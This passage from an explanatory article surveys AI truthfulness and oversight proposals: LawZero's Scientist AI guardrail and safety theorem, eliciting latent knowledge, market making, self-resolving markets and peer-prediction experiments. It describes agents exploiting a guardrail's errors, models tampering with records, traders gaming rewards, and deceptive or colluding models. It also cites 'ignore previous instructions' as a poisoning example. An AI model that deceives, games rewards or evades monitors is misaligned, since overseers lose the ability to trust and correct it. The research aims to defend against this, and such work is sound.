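Bengio and colleagues also let the agent act at random with nothing blocked, to compare the estimates with the true probabilities. At large values of α, the cautious rule overestimated harm far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the rule usually underestimated that chance. A guardrail can therefore have a good overall record and still fail on the actions that matter most. These underestimates don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing in this game once α is above about 0.001, the prior of the true list.

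The game is also much easier than any real use, because the true theory is on the list, the program can calculate the posterior exactly, and harm is a number above a limit. Bengio and colleagues leave problems open, including how to approximate the posterior with a neural network, how to limit false alarms, and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Rewriting text as facts and reports

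Nobody can list every theory about the real world. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, therefore wants to train a neural network to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the design Scientist AI and its central component the Predictor. If someone enters "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", the Predictor returns a probability.

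Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as persuading or entertaining. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on such text learns how people pursue goals through language as well as facts about the world. It also learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true. LawZero therefore rewrites the training text. It states direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven results in the form "X is true". Everything else becomes "someone wrote X", with the source and date, which LawZero calls a communication act, so a false claim becomes a true record of who made it. The system also uses the "X is true" form for hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate.

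Take the sentence "The strike at the port ended on Monday" from an imaginary newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*. It would pass through the system as follows:

1. The rewriting program stores "The *Harbour Gazette* reported on 3 March 2026: 'The strike at the port ended on Monday.'" This record is true even if the newspaper was wrong.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that might account for the report. It must include "the strike at the port ended on Monday", and it may add others, such as "the port's owner sent out a press release".
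3. The Predictor assigns a probability to each hypothesis. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the hypotheses explain this report together with the other records, such as a measurement of how many containers the cranes moved on Tuesday.
4. A user who wants to know about the strike asks for the probability of "the strike at the port ended on Monday". Asking whether the *Gazette* would print that sentence is a different question and can get a different answer.

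How strongly a report counts as evidence depends on its source. Suppose the chance that the strike had ended was 50% before the report appeared, and the *Gazette* had a 90% chance of printing the sentence if the strike had ended and a 10% chance if it had not. The report raises the probability to 90%. The same sentence in a second, equally reliable newspaper that did its own reporting raises it to about 99%. If the second newspaper merely copied the first, the probability stays at 90%. A model that learns to imitate text is trained on two copies of the same sentence in both cases.

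The second step matters because most text outside mathematics and science will take the "someone wrote" form. Without the compulsory hypothesis, the Predictor would get little practice in judging whether claims about politics or psychology are true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do but do not give a finished algorithm. Someone still has to decide, for instance, whether the crane log is a measurement or a claim by the port's owner.

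### No reward for consequences

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle has no incentive to make its forecasts come true, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Bengio and colleagues instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of records and forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of its answers. They call this consequence invariance.

The rule also covers less obvious kinds of feedback. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on how accurate their forecasts are in use. Firms routinely keep the version of a product that works best for their customers, but doing so here would bring back the selection for consequences that the rule is meant to exclude. Developers are still allowed to record later events in a new dataset for another training run.

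The Predictor should still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions of the form "if you gave the answer *q*, how likely would this event be?" They consider ensuring accurate answers to these questions an open problem. For self-fulfilling forecasts, separate software looks for an answer that stays correct after publication, such as the profit forecast of 10.5 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. If several answers qualify, the software chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

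The formal definition relies on symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the published forecast can influence. A predictor that meets the condition cannot steer the number towards +5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It can still steer the number towards 0, because 0 stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection this gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also admit that the condition is hard to test from outside.

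The guardrail uses the Predictor twice, as an example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows. A user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the system uses the Predictor again to estimate the chance of serious harm if it answers (30% in the example) and if it stays silent. The difference is too large, so it returns "noprediction". With an agent, the system would compare a proposed action with a safe default in the same way.

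Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in the log-odds of harm between giving an answer and giving none. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of harm. An answer that raises this chance from 1% to 30% increases the log-odds by about 3.7. Doubling any small risk increases them by about 0.7, whether the risk goes from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million. The method assumes that silence is the safe choice, but a medical system that withholds a warning can do harm.

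### What the safety theorem bounds

Training never produces a perfect Predictor, and an imperfect one might underestimate harm in just the cases where the guardrail needs it most. The safety theorem concerns this risk. People first specify a harmful event and the largest acceptable increase in its log-odds over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind its own guardrail would exceed that limit. At every step of training, the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the current Predictor is dangerous:

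*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

All the networks that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups whose members have nearly the same training error. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in each group and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

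The proof is only a few lines long because the two quantities already contain most of the conclusion. The argument for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking both are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either one in practice.

They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because a major harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each of these errors occurs in 1% of predictors, independently of the others, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

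A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the Predictor hasn't learned that emotional dependence is harmful, it may approve all 10,000 messages because of that single gap. The appendix to the theorem allows for this possibility. The rarity argument fails if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little change in its training error. Whether they do is an empirical question.

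Consequence invariance is the reason to expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small. If no training signal depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose to test this by repeating training runs and searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Because the search might miss some, finding none would not prove the claim.

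The wider argument for safety also assumes that the prior and the data were not chosen to produce a harmful result, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use. Acceptable risk on each answer does not guarantee this. In the bandit game, 25 individually acceptable risks added up to a 93% chance of an explosion.

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain nothing about a new hazard, a Predictor that ignores it may not count as dangerous, however much damage follows. The theorem does not cover mistakes of this kind, which come from too little data or computing power. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety paper,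 describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even an accurate model may fail to report what it has learned. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose people train a model to answer "Have the bearings arrived?" and mark its answers against the warehouse records. As long as the records are right, the model can earn full marks by reporting either whether the bearings have arrived or what a person reading the records would believe, so the training data doesn't favour one over the other. If an agent then records a false delivery, and the model has camera images of the empty shelf, it will answer "no" if it learned to report whether the bearings have arrived, but "yes" if it learned to report what a person reading the records would believe.

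In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) offers a partial answer. Users can ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would say, by phrasing the question in the form that the training data reserve for facts. The Predictor then answers "true" if the probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, a confident answer will be correct. The Predictor may still answer "unknown" when it has the information to do better. He considers this acceptable for a guardrail, which can block any action whose safety is unknown.

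We can rarely be certain whether harm will occur, so Bengio replaces that question with one that has a definite answer. Given the data and the prior, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, and a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle determine which.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) make the claim about confident answers precise. In one version, an error occurs when the Predictor gives a probability above 95% but the exact posterior is below 90%, or when it makes the corresponding mistake near zero. Among the questions people ask, the share with such errors shrinks towards zero as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the exact posterior on nearly all of these questions. Critics would want to know whether a real network would do this.

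The word "nearly" also matters when an agent is choosing the questions. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be confident and wrong in rare cases, and an agent can search for those cases. Suppose a harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of getting past the guardrail. If the agent tries 1,000 versions and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Bengio himself raised this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast and compared it to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. He proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable its answer is, so that the guardrail can reject doubtful cases. This helps only if errors in the reliability estimate are harder to exploit than errors in the harm estimate.

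The false delivery is a harder test, because the posterior may not determine what "arrived" means. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the same difficulty with two theories, one about whether harm has occurred and one about whether someone has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. If the recording system fails, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a sufficiently small α, the cautious rule is very likely to keep both theories until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the right theory, the guardrail could then try to block the first attempt at tampering.

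The Scientist AI guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over plausible theories instead of taking the worst case among them. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of causing harm on one reading of the evidence and none on another, and the harmful reading has a probability of 10%. The average is 9%, while the worst-case rule would use 90% if it counted the harmful reading as plausible. The designers can compensate with a low threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Independent measurements, such as a weight sensor on the shelf or a customer's receipt for the bearings, would help more because they give different evidence depending on whether the goods arrived or someone only recorded their arrival. If the agent can falsify every such source, the two readings remain indistinguishable.

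Bengio and colleagues also rely on the Explainer, which must state its hypotheses in words so that the Predictor can check them against each other. They concede that a network might contain information that never appears in these statements, and that a hidden process might even produce coherent explanations while lowering the harm estimates that matter. They reply that such a process would need many coordinated errors, which the safety theorem treats as rare. This reply is therefore only as strong as the argument that *R*<sub>shell</sub> and *C*<sub>bad</sub> are small.

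Treating "unknown" as unsafe can also block useful actions, and none of these results limits how often the Predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have given a confident answer. In the bandit game, the safest settings blocked almost everything and left the agent with little reward. A firm would probably switch off a guardrail that stopped most useful work.

### Drifting meanings, poisoned data and practical doubts

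When asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the hypotheses. The Predictor could come to use "the strike ended" to mean something slightly different, such as "newspapers stopped reporting the strike". He has arguments that this should not happen but cannot rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the Predictor's use of words with that of an ordinary language model. Agreement would show that the Predictor uses words as people do, but the Predictor could still give the wrong answer in cases where people would be deceived.

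Bengio and colleagues add that a shifted meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all at once, which makes it a complicated way to explain the data. They propose testing for shifts with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim. They also argue that random shifts are harmless and that only shifts that consistently hide harm would be dangerous. Their argument again depends on such shifts being rare.

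Another member of the audience asked about poisoned data, meaning false or malicious text that an attacker plants in the training set. The rewriting gives some protection because it turns a thousand websites that call a poison harmless into a thousand records of what those websites claimed, and "ignore previous instructions" into a record that someone wrote those words. The weak point is the boundary between claims and facts, because the system will treat a false reading as a fact if an attacker gets it accepted as a measurement. Bengio proposes reserving the factual form for data that are known to be true and securing the process that collects them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out attacks on the rewriting program or attacks that change much of the training data.

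A practical objection is that customers want agents, so a system that only predicts may lose to competitors that act. In the interview, Bengio said that a guardrail around existing agents could be useful fairly early. In the longer term, he wants to build an agent from the Predictor by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that critics had once objected to the plan because a predictor is so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio believes that a modified training method can preserve the guarantees, but the published theorem does not cover such agents. Training the Predictor on the results of its actions would also break consequence invariance.

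Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach would not take a decade, because it can reuse the networks and training methods behind current models. But the safety paper advises against starting the Predictor from an existing language model, because the guarantees require training on rewritten data from the beginning. It does suggest adapting an existing model as an experiment, to test whether the method improves safety and accuracy.

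Experimental evidence for the full design would require a trained Predictor, but the safety paper contains proofs and proposed tests rather than experimental results. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating the components one at a time. The July 2026 press release also describes experiments as future work. The 2024 bandit results are useful evidence about cautious harm estimates, but they involve neither rewritten text nor a neural network trained to judge statements about the world.

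## Theory and tests: judging claims that cannot be checked directly

Nobody will ever check most of the statements that AI systems make, because checking takes time and many statements leave no record. Evans and colleagues want a standard that covers these statements too. It would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", the avoidable false statements described earlier, though they suggest it could become stricter over time. They prefer this standard to a rule against harmful falsehoods, because judging harm requires tracing what happened after each statement, and some victims never find out that a system deceived them.

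Certification bodies would apply the standard to whole systems, and adjudication bodies would apply it to individual statements that someone had challenged. Industry could set up these bodies, or governments could create them by law. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests might capture them and use them for censorship or propaganda. They therefore want AI systems to remain free to propose unusual theories, and advise adjudicators not to rely heavily on precedent. They also suggest decentralised bodies, which are harder to capture than a single office, modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets.

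One critic replied that open-source projects and prediction markets work only where feedback from reality is clear and fairly quick. Programmers soon find out whether their code runs, but no market can settle what causes different outcomes between social groups. Wikipedia and academia both face complaints of political bias on such questions. Defenders of the proposal answered that most questions people ask an AI system, such as whether a doctor has experience in a particular field, are not controversial, so a somewhat biased body could still judge them fairly. The critic still worried that a system trained to satisfy a biased judge might learn to advance the judge's politics in its other answers.

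Even an unbiased body can check only a small share of statements, so several proposals try to use a few good checks to influence the rest.

### Auditing a few claims at random

The simplest method is a random audit with a large penalty. Suppose a false claim gains an agent 1 unit of reward if nobody detects it, and auditors examine 2% of claims. If they catch the agent, it receives a penalty *P* instead of the gain. The expected reward from the false claim is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × *P*, which is negative only if *P* exceeds 49. In general, if the gain is *g* and the chance of detection is *d*, the penalty must exceed *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

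The result depends on how accurate the audits are. If auditors recognise only half of the false claims they examine, the chance of detection falls to 1% and the penalty must exceed 99. If auditors instead condemn true claims in 5% of their audits, with a 2% audit rate and a penalty of 49, an honest agent loses about 0.05 per claim on average, so it would earn more by staying silent about anything worth less than that.

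A large enough penalty may not be available. A firm can fine a supplier, but an AI system has no money, and developers often limit rewards to keep training stable. If the largest possible penalty equals the gain from a false claim, auditors must detect more than half of all false claims to deter lying. Audits are better at stopping repeated false claims than single ones. If auditors examine 2% of claims, they have an 87% chance of examining at least one of an agent's 100 false claims, but a 98% chance of missing a single, very profitable one.

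Prediction-augmented evaluation makes each audit more useful by asking forecasters to predict its result. Suppose Samantha, a widely trusted reviewer, rates research papers from 1 to 10. Each month, forecasters look at 100 new papers and state how likely each rating is. A random draw then selects ten papers for Samantha to review, and the forecasters are scored on those ten with a proper scoring rule. Readers rely on the forecasts for the other 90. Quick four-hour reviews of all 100 papers would take Samantha 400 hours. In the same time, she can spend 40 hours on each of the ten.

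Since the forecasters don't know which papers Samantha will review, they have a reason to forecast all 100 carefully. The draw also doesn't depend on their forecasts, so they can't influence it, unlike forecasters in a decision market. Samantha could instead review the papers with the most doubtful forecasts. She would probably find more errors this way, but forecasters might neglect the papers they didn't expect her to choose. Some forecasters might also learn which arguments she likes and write summaries for her, which could speed up her work or bias it.

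The forecasts predict Samantha's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If she overrates long papers, accurate forecasters will overrate them too, and the error will spread from ten papers to 100. The method suits statements that an expensive investigation could settle, such as whether an agent followed its instructions in a long series of steps. It cannot help if the investigation would reach the wrong answer.

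### Rewarding arguments that change a forecast

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different target in *AI safety via market making* (2020). He wanted a model to predict what a person would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Training involves two models and works as follows:

1. The first model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the person will eventually give to a statement.
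2. The second model, the trader, writes an argument intended to move this prediction as far as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the market maker for having predicted it.

For example, the market maker might start by giving the statement "the supplier has shipped the bearings" an 80% chance of being true. The trader presents evidence that the carrier has no record of the parcel, and the prediction falls to 30%. The trader then adds that this carrier updates its records a day late, and the prediction rises to 60%. If no other argument changes the prediction, training should teach the market maker to predict 60% from the start. After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the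 trader.

Hubinger's design requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimises only its score on the current step. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. It could also move the prediction from 80% to 30% with a false argument and then back with a correction, earning two rewards without adding any information. Hubinger proposed checking for such planning during training, but conceded that nobody knew whether the checks would work.

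The person's final belief can also be wrong. If false arguments are more convincing than true ones, the best market maker will predict the false conclusion, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Hubinger hoped to reduce this risk by letting the trader question the earlier version of itself that wrote an argument and inspect that version's internal workings for signs of a lie.

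In the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, a commenter described how errors could support each other. Suppose the person trusts the market maker's answers to other questions. The trader can defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The person would notice these mistakes, but might miss similar ones in equations too long to check, where each step from one equation to the next is valid. The commenter thought that other arguments might break such circles in practice and wanted to see experiments.

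Verified outcomes could provide a firmer basis for judging claims that cannot be checked directly. Investors fund a promising invention years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so the inventor benefits early from being right. Developers could imitate this by training a forecaster on events with known outcomes, then rewarding a second model for ideas that change the forecaster's predictions about future events. The second model would receive a reward today for an idea about 2030. The forecaster's accuracy is crucial because, until 2030, nothing else can distinguish a good idea from a merely persuasive one.

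If the reward does not depend on any outcomes, the models may settle on a shared falsehood. For example, they could all swap the meanings of "arrived" and "missing" and earn the same rewards as before. A researcher who designs markets for AI systems that do mathematics has suggested that a small, steady supply of testable facts would prevent this, because the swapped meanings would fail every test. The researcher called this a hypothesis and had not yet tried it, even on artificial data. The models would probably also have to be unable to tell which statements are testable. Otherwise they could report accurately on the parcels that a clerk will count and keep the shared falsehood for everything else.

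Experiments have so far tested the exchange of arguments but not the training. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) used a toy version to show that openly available models could play both roles. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the exchange with 16 models, which received instructions but no further training. The same model played both the market maker and the trader. A run ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the final judgement with that of the first.

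The table gives the average change in percentage points for each family of models. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and the other three tests require moral judgements.

| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
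| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results for individual models varied much more. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 17 points and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 0.6. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count roughly measures its size.) Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

Comparing the last answer with the first does not separate the trader's contribution to the gain from the effect of having more chances to reconsider. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, though debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point. They assumed that both players acted in good faith, so their results provide little evidence about a trader that training has made skilled at misleading people,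 which is the case Hubinger's proposal has to handle.

### Paying forecasters by the last forecast

Market making still needs a person to give the final answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecaster instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all earlier forecasts, adds some private information and reports a probability. After each report, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it closes, the last report is used in place of the outcome. The market pays most forecasters according to how much they improved the forecast, judged by that last report, and pays the last few a flat fee.

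For a yes/no question, let *p* be the previous forecast, *q* the forecaster's own report and *r* the last report. The payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the log score applied to a probability instead of a known outcome. If a forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the last report is 80%, the payment is 0.8 × 0.34 − 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.17. If the last report is 40%, the forecaster loses about 0.17. A forecaster who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, so a group cannot profit by repeating the starting figure.

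The last forecaster has seen more information than anyone before them, so their report is a reasonable substitute for the truth. But if a market pays people simply for agreeing with a later forecaster, two motives for dishonesty remain. One arises when the later forecaster cannot see the earlier report. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two people each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. The first person's clue points to "yes", so she believes 80%. She expects the second person's forecast to average only 61%, because the second clue may point to "no". She therefore earns more on average by reporting 61% than by reporting her true belief. Some prediction markets face a related difficulty because they settle disputes through votes by token holders.

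The other motive arises when the later forecaster can see the report and trusts it. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, the previous forecast was 50%, and the last forecaster has no other information and copies the report. An honest report then earns 0.08, while a report of 99% earns 0.64.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that enough independent information arriving later removes both motives. The later evidence outweighs the exaggeration, so a forecaster can hardly influence the last report and does best to predict it honestly. How many later forecasters are needed depends on how much each one knows. If each has an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, then by their formula 21 are guaranteed to keep the distortion in the expected last report below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149. The people at the end of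 the queue get the flat fee because too little information arrives after them.

The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same prior and have clues that are independent once the truth is known. It shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no single forecaster gains by lying if all the others are honest. A group could still push the last report towards a false answer. In an ordinary prediction market, other traders could profit by betting against the group and waiting for the outcome, but here they can't because the outcome is never revealed.

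Independence may be the hardest assumption to meet with AI forecasters. If 21 forecasters are copies of one language model and have all read the same mistaken article, the other 20 forecasts add little evidence to the first.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is sceptical about paying traders in an ordinary market according to its own final price. Such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. The review discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientific findings were tested for replication. Its organisers paid traders by the final prices because the replications took too long. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because traders expected their pay to depend on the real results when they made their predictions.

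### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction applies a similar idea to separate answers instead of a sequence of forecasts. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the method with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, though the obvious answer is three. People who know the correct answer can usually predict that others will say three, but people who say three rarely expect anyone to say four. A listener who can't solve the puzzle can therefore get some evidence of who understands it from how well people predict each other's answers.

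The method for language models uses three roles. One model, the source, gives the answer that the method will score. Another model, the target, answers the same question. A third model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert even though it may be very weak, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

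The source gets a positive score if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer, and a negative score if it misleads the expert. An empty answer leaves the expert's estimate unchanged and scores zero. The program repeats this for every pair of models and every expert, and adds up the scores.

Suppose Alice is the source and Bob the target. Before reading Alice's answer, the expert gives a 60% chance that Bob will say three and 40% that he will say four. If Alice says three, the expert raises the chance that Bob will say three to 80%. If she says four, the expert raises the chance that he will say four to 70%. With natural logarithms, Alice's scores are:

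| Alice's answer | Bob says three | Bob says four |
|---|---|---|
| Three | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Four | −0.69 | +0.56 |

If Alice has worked out that the answer is four and shares the expert's view of Bob, she thinks there is a 70% chance that he will say four too. Saying four then earns her 0.18 on average, and saying three loses her 0.40. But if she knows that Bob is bad at puzzles and has only a 20% chance of saying four, saying three earns her 0.09 on average, and the correct answer, four, loses her 0.44. The guarantee of honesty therefore requires everyone to have the same prior about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided there are many models and experts whose priors are drawn independently from the same population.

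### A small expert against a large deceiver

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged a model and then tried to repair it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. For the repair, they scored answers from four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as Llama. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the scoring never used the known correct answers.

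The training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on a model judge's ratings of answer quality, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on undamaged Llama models. This supports using peer prediction to undo induced deception, but it is not evidence that the method can make a normal model more truthful. Three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so honest answers were also in the majority.

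A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's ratings did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing the expert to a juror. The less of the case a juror can work out alone, the more an honest witness helps and the more damage a dishonest one does.

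The advantage varied between pairs of models. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the deceptive version on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen as the expert and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen answering, the honest version scored higher on only 44%. In most of these tests, the deceptive models were following written instructions. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people, and found the same advantage with small experts. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current systems that deceive more skilfully.

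Distinguishing honesty from deception is also easier than identifying correct answers. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and correctness, which was 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.19 for the best peer-prediction expert, which had 0.5 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter peer-prediction expert, the correlation was negative, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores.

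Averaging over whole subjects gave much stronger correlations with accuracy, but only in some fields. The correlations were about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious weakness for supervision by facts, because statements about ordinary events are more like general knowledge than mathematics. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar priors in scientific subjects, which would fit the theory's assumptions better.

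The proof for peer prediction, like the one for self-resolving markets, covers the case where one model lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested more liars in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one model was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. A larger and more varied group should make collusion harder, although Qiu and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, not a solution. Models from the same developer might also give matching false answers without colluding, because they learned from the same data.

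Peer prediction also gives a model no reason to reveal something that only it knows. The purchasing agent that ordered 400 bearings may be the only system that knows about the order. If so, a truthful report won't help anyone predict what other models say, and the agent gets no reward for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest in their slides adding more models, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows. For an agent's own actions, giving another system independent access to the supplier's records would do this directly, and an auditor could then check the order against those records without peer prediction.

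## Theory: what facts alone cannot decide

Suppose all these methods worked, and an oracle answered every factual question correctly. The manufacturer could learn that switching to a new bearing supplier would save $2,000 a month, and that the new supplier's factory has three more worker injuries a year than the present supplier's. The firm would still have to decide whether to accept those injuries for that saving, and more facts about the factory would not settle the question.

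### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government in which citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs through decision markets. Elected representatives handle the question of values by defining a measure of national welfare, which officials later calculate. Traders handle the factual question of how each proposed policy would affect that measure. They bet on what the measure will be if the policy becomes law and on what it will be otherwise. If the prices clearly show higher expected welfare with the policy, it becomes law.

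Hanson's reason is that democracies often adopt policies that informed people already know to be harmful. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he wants to replace only the second. His evidence is about forecasting. For example, betting odds have beaten racetrack experts, and orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a weakness of using markets this way, which is that their prices estimate what will happen *given* a decision, and this can differ from what the decision *causes*. If a board keeps an unpopular chief executive, traders may infer that it knows something good about her, and the price will then make keeping her look better than it is.

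*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) suggests starting with an average of the logarithm of future GDP, the total value of what a country produces, with later years discounted by a few percent annually. The choice of discount rate is a value judgement. Suppose a policy raises GDP by 4% for ten years and lowers it by 2% in every year after that. At a discount rate of 5%, the policy is as good as a permanent rise of about 0.3% in GDP, so it passes. At 2%, it is as bad as a permanent fall of about 1%, so it fails. Even if traders agreed on every fact about the policy, the result would still depend on how much voters care about later generations.

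Bengio divides the work in a similar way for AI. After his talk on Scientist AI, a listener asked how a system that judges harm would know about human values. Bengio answered that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, hopefully a democratic one, and that people would set the red lines. His predictor would then estimate the chance that an action crosses a red line.

This leaves open whose values count and in what form. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) lists possible answers to whose values count, from one person or company to all of humanity. As for their form, an agent could follow people's instructions, satisfy the preferences they reveal through their behaviour, or serve their wellbeing. If a customer orders a tenth bottle of whisky in a week, two agents with the same accurate beliefs about whisky may act differently. One that follows instructions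 will buy it, while one that serves the customer's wellbeing may not.

Some critics doubt that people can neatly separate values from beliefs. A voter who wants longer prison sentences may value punishment in itself or believe that it reduces crime, and may not know which. Kenton and colleagues report a related doubt about AI, that the choice of values affects which technical methods will work, because a firm can easily record instructions but has no comparable record of wellbeing. Hanson's system partly addresses this objection. A later version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* allows the measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, apart from their other effects. A firm could likewise count every lie its agent tells against the agent, even when the lie raises profit, but it would have to decide how much each lie should count.

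### When the measure is a poor proxy

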